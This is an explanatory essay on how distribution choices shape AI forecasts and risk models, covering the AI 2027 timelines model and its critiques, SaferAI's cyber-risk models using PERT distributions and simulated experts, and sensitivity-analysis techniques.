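Time horizons are measured in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland requires a very long horizon partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and partly because the people METR timed were new to the code and less expert than the best engineers.

The forecasters assigned probabilities to the growth curves separately. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The remaining 10% went to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% more time than the last. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively. One argument for superexponential growth was that moving from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than moving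 from one-day to two-day tasks. For all three curves, the model also adds a speed-up from using AI in AI research.

The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback.

Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second. Jurkovic's was 2027 with both. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who used only the second method, got a median of 2032.

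### A doubling time of 0.5 to 18 months

The second method uses a wider distribution for the doubling time because it needs the value at the moment AI masters RE-Bench. Both the original April text, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, and the current version give an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months. The fitted lognormal has a median of √(0.5 × 18) = 3 months and a σ of ln(18/0.5)/(2 × 1.282) ≈ 1.40, so its mean is 3e^(σ²/2) ≈ 8 months.

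This distribution has an error factor of 10, the usual value for many nuclear components. Just over half of its mean comes from the 10% of values above 18 months. An analyst who misread the ends of the interval as the 5th and 95th percentiles would calculate a mean of 5.4 months.

With median inputs, the time horizon has to grow from 2.7 hours to 89 hours, or about five doublings. Under exponential growth, these doublings take 2.5 months at the 10th percentile of the doubling time, 15 months at the median and 90 months at the 90th percentile. The mean is 40 months. Lifland's simulation, which also varied the time horizons and the growth curve, gave a median of 18 months and an 80% interval of 2 to 144 months.

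The headline forecast is a median, so the 8-month mean doesn't directly affect it. The long upper tail mainly affects the late end of the forecast, such as Lifland's 90th percentile for the second method, which was after 2050.

Adding several lognormal gaps can raise the median of the total above the sum of their medians. The medians of Lifland's other six gaps add up to 24.5 months, and their means add up to 68. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, the median of their total would be 24.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7, which raises it to about 30, because a very large gap can add years to the total while a very small one can save only a few months.

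Fitting a lognormal to a forecaster's interval can also produce a median that differs from the forecaster's own. FutureSearch's forecasters gave a median of 18.3 months for the gap for working without feedback, with an interval of 1.7 to 58 months. A lognormal fitted to that interval has a median of 9.9 months. Lifland and Jurkovic say they fitted the gap distributions to the intervals, so an analyst using the stated medians would get a different forecast.

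### Separating the distributions from the growth curve

The first method is simple enough to separate the effects of the distributions from those of the growth curve. Growing from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings. If the first doubling takes t months, n doublings take nt months under exponential growth and t(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months under superexponential growth.

The table uses Lifland's inputs and the fitted median doubling time of 4.7 months. It leaves out AI's effect on research, the time needed to cut costs and the lead of internal models.

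| | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed, all inputs at their medians | 77 months | 39 months |
| Median time, inputs drawn from their distributions | 74 months | 37 months |
| Chance by the end of 2027, all inputs at their medians | 0% | 0% |
| Chance by the end of 2027, inputs drawn from their distributions | 11% | 41% |

Switching the curve halves the median time, whereas switching from fixed inputs to distributions hardly changes it. But with fixed inputs, neither curve gives any chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The choice of curve therefore matters most for estimating a central date, while both choices matter for estimating the chance of an early one.

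The required time horizon matters much less than its very wide range suggests. Its lognormal distribution has a mean of about 10,700 years, but the model uses only the number of doublings needed, which depends on the logarithm of the horizon. Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years adds 33 months under exponential growth, but only four months under superexponential growth, where later doublings are very quick.

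### The critique by titotal

In June 2025, a writer known as titotal published a detailed critique of the model. They argued that it lacked the empirical support or strong theory that people should demand before basing life decisions on a model. Their main technical objection was to the superexponential curve.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.7 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 47 months, whatever its starting value. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes requires 36 extra doublings, which add 14 years under exponential growth but only eight months under superexponential.

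The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the calculation but rejects the comparison. If AI had a much shorter time horizon today, the group would also expect the current doubling time to be longer, because it thinks doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. A change to one of these inputs should therefore come with a change to the other. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it means that varying one input at a time can give misleading results.

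The group also defended the idea that an AI's time horizon could become infinite. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon's growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The argument supports some acceleration before that point but doesn't show when it starts or how strong it is. The group admitted that its original reasoning was underdeveloped, though it now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

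The April model used a single value for the 10% figure, not a distribution. In the trend calculation above, changing it to 5% raises the time needed from 39 to 54 months, and changing it to 15% lowers the time to 29 months. Lifland later compared the difficulty of different doublings by intuition. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. The equation may therefore be wrong to assume a constant percentage, and giving that percentage a distribution would not correct the error.

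Titotal also suggested representing uncertainty about the starting time horizon, which the group expected to have little effect. If the true starting value were 30 minutes instead of 15, AI would need one fewer doubling, which would shorten the timeline by about five months under exponential growth.

The critique also found that a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores was not used directly in the simulation. The fit predicted that AI would reach the required score of 1.5 in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic instead entered their own judgements. Lifland's 80% interval ended in January 2031 and Jurkovic's in November 2026. They had reported that the fit was not very sensitive to the maximum possible score, but they had tested only values near 2. With a maximum below 1.5, AI would never reach the required score. The group clarified the text and agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose.

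Finally, titotal ran the model backwards and found that it fitted past data poorly. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the wider disagreement to differing views on how closely a model's curves should match the past. Although the poor fit exposed a real error, the group gave past data less weight than titotal did because the points were few and came from different sets of tasks. It agreed that many different curves fit those points.

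### What the corrections changed

The error was in how the code interpolated the speed-up from using AI in research. Lifland estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start of the forecast and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time of a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these figures, 3.06. Lifland had intended to interpolate the *extra* speed, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. The geometric mean of those figures is 0.87, so research at the halfway point should have been 1.87 times as fast.

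Fixing this moved the first method's median nine months later without changing any input distribution. It also brought the model's account of past AI speed-ups closer to the group's estimates. The superexponential curve then fitted past time horizons much better and the exponential curve fitted them worse, though the group said the good fit was partly luck.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, following suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each change on the median date:

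| Change | Type of change | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model diminishing returns to research more accurately | Equation | +13 months | +8 months |
| Make superexponential growth more likely at longer time horizons | Equation | +5 months | −1 month |
| Add uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | Distribution | +3 months | +2 months |
| Raise software's share from 50% to 55% | Central value | −1 month | −3 months |
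| Revise growth in the research workforce | Growth path | 0 | +4 months |
| Revise growth in compute | Growth path | 0 | +2 months |
| Add uncertainty about the 10% reduction per doubling | Distribution | +1 month | +1 month |

Random variation between simulations could shift each figure by a month or two. Even so, the two changes that only added uncertainty moved the first method's median by about four months, compared with 18 months for the whole revision. The distributions could still have mattered for the tails. After the May revision, the first method's 80% interval ran from April 2026 to 2052, instead of ending in 2039 as before.

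With the later bug fix included, Lifland's median for the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The AI Futures Project considers this a substantial correction but still thinks the original model was useful, because people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines and would otherwise rely on intuition alone.

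The group also found little difference between the simulation's median and the result of setting every input to its median. This supports titotal's decision to analyse the model with median inputs, at least for central dates, but it doesn't justify using them to estimate the chance of arrival by 2027.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods with a single model and a slightly different milestone, an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff but need not be 30 times as fast. The model still uses METR's trend, but each doubling now requires a certain increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. Calendar dates therefore depend on how quickly compute, the research workforce and AI's contribution to research grow.

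The group removed the RE-Bench step and made the remaining gap between test tasks and real work optional. It also raised the median doubling time from 4.5 months to about 5.5–6 months and lowered the median reduction per doubling from 10% to 8%. In the simple superexponential calculation, the two new medians lengthen the wait from 39 months to about 53.

The new model's median for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old one's. The group attributed this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and said that the modelling changes had moved its views more than new evidence. Lifland's median in the model was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and possible data shortages, and his adjusted 10th and 90th percentiles were mid-2027 and 2085.

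The "doubling difficulty growth factor" still has an especially large effect. It is the ratio of the effective compute needed for one doubling to the amount needed for the previous one, in orders of magnitude. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, and the new median of 0.92 gives the 8% reduction. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this factor could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The later dates are probably more sensitive because growth in compute may slow, and each extra order of magnitude would then take longer to obtain.

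METR's alternative has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its result depends most on how quickly the returns to software research diminish and how quickly AI automates the work. METR concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification. The simpler model's similar central date is some reassurance about the overall structure, but it doesn't show which value of the growth factor is right in the larger model.

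### Updates during 2026

The AI Futures Project began to revise its forecasts regularly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In a later update, the group reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly, but that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in them.

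Both updates describe a company as having an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first-quarter update moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier. That shift was smaller than the December 2025 model's, which had moved the median three to five years later, mostly because the group rewrote its equations.

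## Cyber-misuse risk models with bounded distributions

SaferAI's December 2025 models of AI-assisted cyberattacks give every uncertain input a maximum, unlike the AI 2027 timelines model, which used lognormal inputs with no upper limit. SaferAI's models estimate yearly economic damage from the four factors in the first section: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per success.

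Murray and colleagues modeled nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They estimated the damage in each at three levels of AI capability: a baseline with no useful AI, the best systems of late 2025, and a hypothetical system that can solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. An attack succeeds only if every step in a chain succeeds, so the chance of success is a product of several probabilities.

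Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's later summary of the project. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. It also estimated the first scenario so that its answers could be compared with the human ones.

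### Why SaferAI chose beta and PERT distributions

The models use beta distributions for probabilities, since these stay between 0 and 1. For counts and costs they use PERT distributions. A PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with a most likely value m. Its density is proportional to (x − a)^(α−1)(b − x)^(β−1), where

α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a)

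The mean of a stretched beta distribution is a + (b − a)α/(α + β). Here α and β always add up to 6, so this simplifies to

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

The number 4 is a convention that sets how tightly the probability clusters around m. Because it is fixed, the analyst can adjust the shape only by changing a, m or b.

The software treats each expert's lowest and highest plausible values as quantiles, based on the expert's stated confidence, and searches for the endpoints a and b that fit them best, keeping a above zero. Unless the expert is 100% confident, the fitted maximum is therefore usually higher than the expert's highest plausible value.

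Murray and colleagues give several reasons for using beta distributions. Beta distributions can be skewed in either direction, and their limits exclude impossible values. Using one family throughout also keeps the method simple and easy to reproduce. They list gamma and lognormal distributions for costs as possible extensions, and say they left them out for simplicity rather than because they were unsuitable. They also note that beta distributions are easy to update with counts of successes and failures, as nuclear analysts do. So far that advantage is unused, because the models only draw random values from the distributions.

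The limits are well justified for probabilities. For the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, the maximum comes from the fitting procedure and not from an argument that higher values are impossible.

### What the maximum excludes

In the baseline for the small-company scenario, the number of criminal groups has a 5th percentile of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a 95th percentile of 40. A PERT distribution that excludes negative values cannot have both a most likely value of 10 and a 5th percentile of 1. Setting the minimum to zero and keeping the other two values gives a 5th percentile of 2.9 and a maximum of 69, so the model never simulates a year with 70 groups. If 1 to 40 were an 80% interval instead of a 90% interval, the maximum would be about 83.

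A lognormal distribution can't match all three numbers either, so the analyst has to decide which two to keep:

| Distribution of the number of groups | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT, 0 to 69 | 2.9 | 10 | 40 | 57 | 18 |
| Lognormal, keeping the most likely value and 95th percentile | 5.3 | 10 | 40 | 97 | 18 |
| Lognormal, keeping the 5th and 95th percentiles | 1 | 1.8 | 40 | 202 | 12 |

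Replacing the PERT with a lognormal raises the 99.9th percentile in both cases but doesn't raise the mean. For this input, the maximum matters when estimating extreme years but hardly affects the average.

SaferAI derived these numbers by multiplying uncertain factors, which is an argument for a lognormal. It started with about 700 ransomware groups and individuals, then multiplied by the estimated shares that were the right size, attacked small companies and used the methods in the scenario. It set several of these shares low at once to get the 5th percentile, and set them high to get the 95th. If the errors in the shares are unrelated, they would partly cancel out, so the range from 1 to 40 may cover more than 90% of the probability.

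The maximum could cause larger errors in estimates of harm. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates total risk if losses are fat-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. They recommend modelling those losses separately. Their main concern is that the experts are asked for the average harm per attack, and people find it hard to account for rare disasters when they estimate an average by intuition.

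Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 on large companies cost $1 million each and one costs $3 billion. The average is about $4 million. An expert who pictures ordinary attacks might give a most likely average of $1 million and a 90% interval from $0.5 million to $2 million. A PERT distribution fitted to those answers has a maximum of about $2.8 million, so the true average is impossible in the model. A lognormal with the same 5th and 95th percentiles would give an average of $4 million or more a probability of about 0.05%. Changing the distribution therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the analyst has to ask the expert about disasters directly.

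### How AI appeared to reduce risk

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage was lower with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Individual factors also fell in several other scenarios. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts sometimes argued that unreliable AI tools would mislead attackers or slow them down. The experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetric intervals than the baseline, even though the prompt included the baseline's intervals. This lowered the mean where the baseline was strongly skewed.

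The small-company baseline can show how this works, although the simulated experts kept most of its skew and its estimated risk rose. The figures with AI below are invented. They represent an expert who thinks AI helps attackers slightly:

| Input | Most likely | 90% interval | PERT mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, baseline | 10 | 1 to 40 | 18 |
| Groups, with AI | 11 | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Attempts per group, baseline | 200 | 75 to 500 | 262 |
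| Attempts per group, with AI | 210 | 120 to 300 | 210 |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year in the baseline and 2,310 with AI, a rise of about 15%. Multiplying the means instead gives about 4,800 and 2,310, a fall of about half. The expert believes AI makes attacks slightly more common, but the model shows the opposite because the with-AI intervals lack the baseline's long upper tails.

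This problem doesn't depend on the maximum, unlike the problem with disasters. A lognormal with a most likely value of 10 and a 95th percentile of 40 has almost the same mean as the PERT, so a narrower interval would reduce its mean in the same way. Reporting medians wouldn't help much either, since the median number of groups also falls, from about 16 to 11.

Being told that attackers have a better tool gives an expert no reason to become more certain about how many attackers there are. A narrower interval would be justified if the expert had learned something that ruled out 40 groups. The analyst could avoid the problem by asking how much AI multiplies each factor, then applying that multiplier to every value drawn from the baseline. A multiplier of 1.1 would raise the mean number of groups by 10%, and an expert who thinks AI hinders attackers could still answer 0.9.

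The same error may affect scenarios in which risk rose. If AI doubles an input's most likely value but the new interval lacks the baseline's skew, the modeled increase is less than a doubling. Murray and colleagues say that increases in other factors usually outweighed this effect, so the error can go unnoticed in a result that looks reasonable.

### Human and simulated experts

For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human answers implied increases in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as those implied by the simulated answers.

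The human answers also gave a much more skewed distribution of total risk, with a mean above the 75th percentile. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that person's answers, which amounts to averaging the experts' probabilities. An expert with high estimates for several factors can therefore produce a long upper tail, even though each factor has a maximum.

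The human panel became more uncertain about extreme outcomes as the hypothetical AI became more capable, as one would expect for systems nobody has seen. The simulated experts did not show this pattern, and their estimates varied less from one another. The five personas may have been too similar. The prompt published in the methodology paper includes a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past and a request for a 90% interval, but the model's uncertainty still didn't resemble the human panel's.

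The human answers had problems too. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This measures consistency with the group rather than accuracy, because no one knows the true values.

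*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested simulated panels on AI-related cyber risk and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with known benchmark results. In one comparison, the simulated panel was closer to a human panel than two human panels were to each other. These results are encouraging for central estimates, but a correlation doesn't test the width or skew of an interval, which caused the apparent reductions in risk.

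### Which factors drove the uncertainty

Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total risk would change if each factor were known. All four factors contributed a similar amount of uncertainty.

The simulated experts' published percentiles for the small-company scenario allow a rough check. For independent factors that are roughly lognormal, the variances of their logarithms add up, so each factor's share of the total can be calculated from the ratio of its 95th percentile to its 5th:

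| Factor, with late-2025 AI | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.44% | 15% | 34 | 45% |
| Number of groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 | 27% |
| Attempts per group | 71 | 588 | 8 | 16% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 | 13% |

The chance of success contributes most to the uncertainty in total risk because it multiplies the uncertainties of many steps. The calculation implies that the 95th percentile of total risk is about 200 times the 5th. The published figures are $1.75 billion and $8.8 million, a ratio of 199. The output is therefore about as wide between those percentiles as it would be with lognormal inputs, and the bounds on the inputs mainly affect the output outside that range.

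Better AI makes the result more uncertain in dollars but not in relative terms. When the AI can solve every benchmark task, the simulated experts' range for total risk runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion. This range is wider in dollars than the one for late-2025 AI, but its upper end is only 96 times its lower end.

A separate analysis divided the *change* in risk caused by AI among the four factors. Again, no factor dominated across the scenarios, although the number of attempts never contributed the most. Each factor's contribution was the logarithm of the ratio of its mean with AI to its baseline mean, so this analysis has the same problem with narrow intervals. In the invented example, it would attribute about 70% of the fall in attempts to AI reducing the number of groups, even though the expert thought AI would increase that number.

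The models also treat the factors as independent. A higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, which SaferAI acknowledges but doesn't model. If those two factors were both lognormal with the percentiles in the table, and their logarithms had a correlation of 0.5, expected damage would be more than 50% higher.

A commenter on SaferAI's summary thought omissions like this were serious enough that it would be better to ask experts directly about total damage. For example, defenders might respond to losses, and governments might intervene if damage became extreme. Such responses would support an upper limit on harm, although the commenter also mentioned new kinds of attack, which would count against one. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that estimating factors separately shows where they disagree. It hopes to use both approaches and compare them.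 It has not yet tested the models against records of real incidents.

### Distributions in other AI risk estimates

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors place the likelihood of a harmful scenario in a band that spans a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, instead of choosing a probability curve. A table then combines this band with a severity level to give a risk level from 0 to 9. Bands suit assessors who can judge an order of magnitude but not a precise probability.

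The choice of distribution also matters when assessors multiply probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that harm follows. If all three are between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product could range from one in a million to one in 1,000, which covers three bands. The mean of the product is about 60 in a million if each probability has a log-uniform distribution over its range, but about 166 in a million, which is in the next band up, if each has a uniform distribution.

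In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters instead estimated the annual probability of a single event, a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical levels of capability. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

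Asking about one threshold avoids having to choose a distribution for the number of deaths. The answer is enough for a decision about that threshold, but not for an estimate of expected deaths. A 1.5% annual chance of such an epidemic would mean 1,500 expected deaths a year if each one killed exactly 100,000 people, but 75,000 if they killed five million on average. The study's headline figures are also medians, which don't show how high the most worried experts' estimates were.

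Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on which AI risks are most severe and who should address them. MIT's presentation of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the experts' probability distributions for the severity of harm, which provide more information about extreme outcomes than a single threshold does. It reports the mean probability of catastrophe, which isn't directly comparable with the medians in the biological study.

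## Testing whether the distribution choice decides the answer

An analyst can find out whether a distribution choice matters by changing it, rerunning the model and checking whether the decision changes. A reviewer with access to the model can do the same. The examples below use a small model of yearly loss that multiplies three independent lognormal inputs:

| Input | Median | Error factor | 5th to 95th percentile |
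|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 3 | 67 to 600 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3 | 0.67% to 6% |
| Average harm per success | $0.5 million | 30 | $17,000 to $15 million |

### A shortcut for models that multiply

Before running any tests, the analyst can work out which input contributes most of the spread. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(loss) = ln(attempts) + ln(chance of success) + ln(harm)

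The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of ln(loss) is the sum of the three inputs' log-variances. For a lognormal input, the log-variance is σ² = (ln(EF)/1.645)². This is 4.275 for harm per success, which has an error factor of 30, and 0.446 for each of the other two inputs, which have error factors of 3. The total is 5.167. Harm per success accounts for 83% of it, and the other two inputs account for about 9% each.

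A product of independent lognormals is itself lognormal. The median loss is 200 × 0.02 × $0.5 million, or $2 million. The mean is e^(5.167/2), or about 13, times the median, which gives $26 million. The error factor is e^(1.645√5.167), or 42, so the 95th percentile is $84 million. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, points out that such formulas need only a desk calculator.

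Multiplying the three error factors would give 270 instead of 42, which would be correct only if all three inputs reached their 95th percentiles together. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, gives a similar example. If three lognormal factors each have a 95th percentile 100 times their 5th, the ratio for the product is about 2,900, whereas multiplying the three ratios would give a million.

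When a model only multiplies and divides independent inputs, their log-variances add, whatever the shapes of their distributions. For a log-uniform range from a to b, the log-variance is (ln(b/a))²/12. An input in the denominator counts the same as one in the numerator, and an input that the model squares counts four times as much. Calculating output percentiles from the total log-variance requires the output to be roughly lognormal, and the method doesn't work for models that add inputs or impose limits.

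### Spread, mean and thresholds

The input that contributes most to the output's spread may have little influence on its mean. Suppose a model multiplies two independent factors, A and B. A is 1 with 80% probability and 0.0001 otherwise, and B is 1 with 99% probability and 1,000 otherwise. A accounts for 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the product. Changing A's low value from 0.0001 to 0.000001 more than doubles A's log-variance but leaves A's mean at 0.80. By contrast, raising the probability of B's high value from 1% to 2% nearly doubles the product's mean.

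B also matters more than A to the probability of exceeding a high threshold. The product exceeds 100 only if A is 1 and B is 1,000, which has a probability of 0.8%. Doubling the chance that B is 1,000 would double this probability to 1.6%, while certainty that A is 1 would raise it only to 1%.

Even measures of spread can give different results. A common one, the first-order Sobol' index, is the expected share of the output's variance that would disappear if the analyst learned an input's true value (Borgonovo, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Mixtures*). To calculate it, the analyst averages the output at each value of the input, then divides the variance of those averages by the output's total variance. In the yearly-loss model, the index for harm is 83% when the output is the logarithm of loss, but 41% when it is in dollars. In dollars, the other two inputs have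 indices of about 0.3% each, and the remaining 59% comes from interactions. For example, a high number of attempts adds far more dollars of loss when harm per success is also high.

Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena (2018), in *Which parameters are important*, list five questions a sensitivity analysis can address, including which inputs matter most and whether a change would alter the best policy. No single method answers all five. Their method uses one set of simulation runs to estimate how the expected output responds to each parameter of the input distributions. An analyst whose decision depends on the expected output needs a measure like this more than each input's share of the output variance.

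### Changing the family, the endpoints and the scale

To test the distribution family, the analyst fits other families to the same percentiles. This shows whether the result depends on parts of the distribution that the evidence doesn't cover. Here are three distributions for harm per success with the same 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles:

| Distribution of harm | Mean yearly loss | Chance above $10 million | Chance above $100 million | Chance above $1 billion |
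|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | $18 million | 29% | 4.2% | 0.02% |
| Lognormal | $26 million | 24% | 4.3% | 0.31% |
| Log-logistic | infinite | 23% | 4.4% | 0.64% |

The distribution family hardly affects the chance of losing more than $100 million, but it changes the chance of losing more than $1 billion about 30-fold.

The next test moves each endpoint by a stated factor, to see whether a plausible error in the range would change the result. The factor should reflect how wrong the endpoint could be, so a guess needs a larger factor than a figure from good records. The table moves one percentile at a time by a factor of three and refits the lognormal:

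| Change to one input | Effect on mean loss if the input is attempts or chance of success | Effect on mean loss if the input is harm |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile three times higher | × 2.3 | × 3.7 |
| 5th percentile three times lower | × 0.76 | × 1.2 |

Lowering the 5th percentile of harm raises the mean loss by about a fifth. The median falls to $0.29 million and the 95th percentile stays at $15 million, but the refitted lognormal is wider and has a longer upper tail. The increase comes from the choice of a lognormal, since new evidence about mild attacks is no reason to expect worse disasters. An analyst who sees a result like this should change only the part of the distribution below the median.

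Changing the scale tests whether the result depends on treating equal ratios or equal differences as equally likely. A uniform distribution for harm from 0 to $15.8 million has the same 95th percentile as the lognormal. Using the uniform distribution raises the mean loss to $49 million and the chance of losing more than $10 million from 24% to 77%, but lowers the chance of losing more than $1 billion to 0.04%. This test is most useful when the analyst has only two endpoints. If an expert has put the median at $0.5 million, the uniform distribution contradicts that evidence because its median is $7.9 million.

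### Changing several inputs together

Tests that change one input at a time can miss combinations that would alter the decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth buying only if the mean loss exceeds $200 million. Tripling the 95th percentile of either attempts or the chance of success raises the mean to $61 million, and tripling the 95th percentile of harm raises it to $97 million. None of these changes justifies the safeguard alone, but tripling the 95th percentiles of attempts and harm together raises the mean to $221 million, which is above the threshold.

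If a model multiplies its inputs, the analyst can predict the joint effect on the mean by multiplying the separate effects. In other models, changing one input at a time can miss the joint effect completely. Suppose the number of victims is the smaller of the number of people an attacker can reach and the number who are vulnerable, and both are 1,000. Raising either one alone has no effect, but raising both tenfold gives ten times as many victims.

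The analyst should change inputs together when they could share an error, for example because the same overconfident expert supplied all the ranges. If the errors are unrelated, the inputs are much less likely to all be wrong in the same direction, and the analyst should say so when reporting the joint result.

Dependence between the true values needs its own test. If the logarithms of harm and the chance of success have a correlation of 0.5, the mean loss doubles. Ferson points out that trying every correlation from −1 to 1 doesn't cover all the possibilities, because correlation measures only one kind of dependence.

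### Experiments on distribution shape

Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, compared the effects of distribution shape and correlation by adding, multiplying and dividing pairs of variables with every combination of normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular distributions. Correlation generally had a small effect on the result, while the choice of shape could have a large one. They cited earlier findings that correlation matters more when it is strong and the variances are large, as in the example above. Haas (1999), in *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment*, found that the method used to simulate a correlation could also change the output substantially.

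In several experiments, the shape of the input distributions affected the tails of the risk distribution more than its middle. Hamed and Bedient (1997), in *On the Effect of Probability Distributions of Input Variables*, studied the cancer risk from swallowing soil contaminated with benzene. They tried normal, lognormal and uniform inputs and calculated the chance that the risk would exceed a threshold. The choice of input distribution had a moderate effect when the threshold was the median of the original risk distribution, and a much greater effect when it was the 95th percentile.

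*Impact of parameter distribution assumptions on distributional estimates of human equivalent doses* (Schacht, 2024) reports a similar pattern for models of how the body processes two solvents. The models estimate the dose that would affect a person as much as a known dose affects laboratory animals. The paper compares five sets of input distributions. For 70-year-old women who swallow chloroform, the choice changed the median dose by at most 3.8% and the 1st percentile by at most 13.1%. The 1st percentile represents the most sensitive people, who are often the main concern when setting a safe limit.

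The shape of the input distributions hardly mattered for most outputs in a study of farm runoff. Haan, Storm and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of Parameter Distributions on Uncertainty Analysis of Hydrologic Models*, simulated a storm over a small field in Arkansas, with eight uncertain inputs and 1,500 runs per simulation. Five simulations used different shapes with the same means and standard deviations. Two more kept the original shapes but cut the standard deviations, one to a half and the other to a quarter.

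| Width of the 90% interval | Five sets of shapes | Half the standard deviation | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runoff (mm) | 44 to 55 | 24 | 13 |
| Sediment (kg) | 490 to 554 | 245 | 127 |
| Dissolved nitrogen (kg per hectare) | 7.4 to 16.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Haan and colleagues concluded that good estimates of the mean and variance matter more than the shape of the distribution. Dissolved nitrogen is an exception, since its interval more than doubled in width between the lognormal-based and normal-based simulations. They found no statistically significant difference between the five sets of shapes for any output, but their test checks whether one simulation tends to give larger values than another, so it can miss a difference in spread.

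The inputs in the runoff study were also fairly well known. None had a standard deviation of more than half its mean, which for a lognormal corresponds to an error factor of about 2.2. *Importance of Distributional Form in Characterizing Inputs to Monte Carlo Risk Assessments* (Haas, 1997) compared four distributions for positive quantities, the lognormal, Weibull, gamma and inverse Gaussian. Their upper tails differed less when the standard deviation was smaller than the mean. A lognormal's standard deviation equals its mean at an error factor of about 3.9, so the runoff result is little reassurance for an input with an error factor of 10 or 30.

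Holding the mean and standard deviation fixed also limits what such experiments can test. A uniform distribution that excludes negative values has a standard deviation of at most 58% of its mean. The lognormal for harm per success has a standard deviation more than eight times its mean, so no such uniform distribution can match it. For wide inputs, the analyst has to hold percentiles fixed instead, and then the mean can change.

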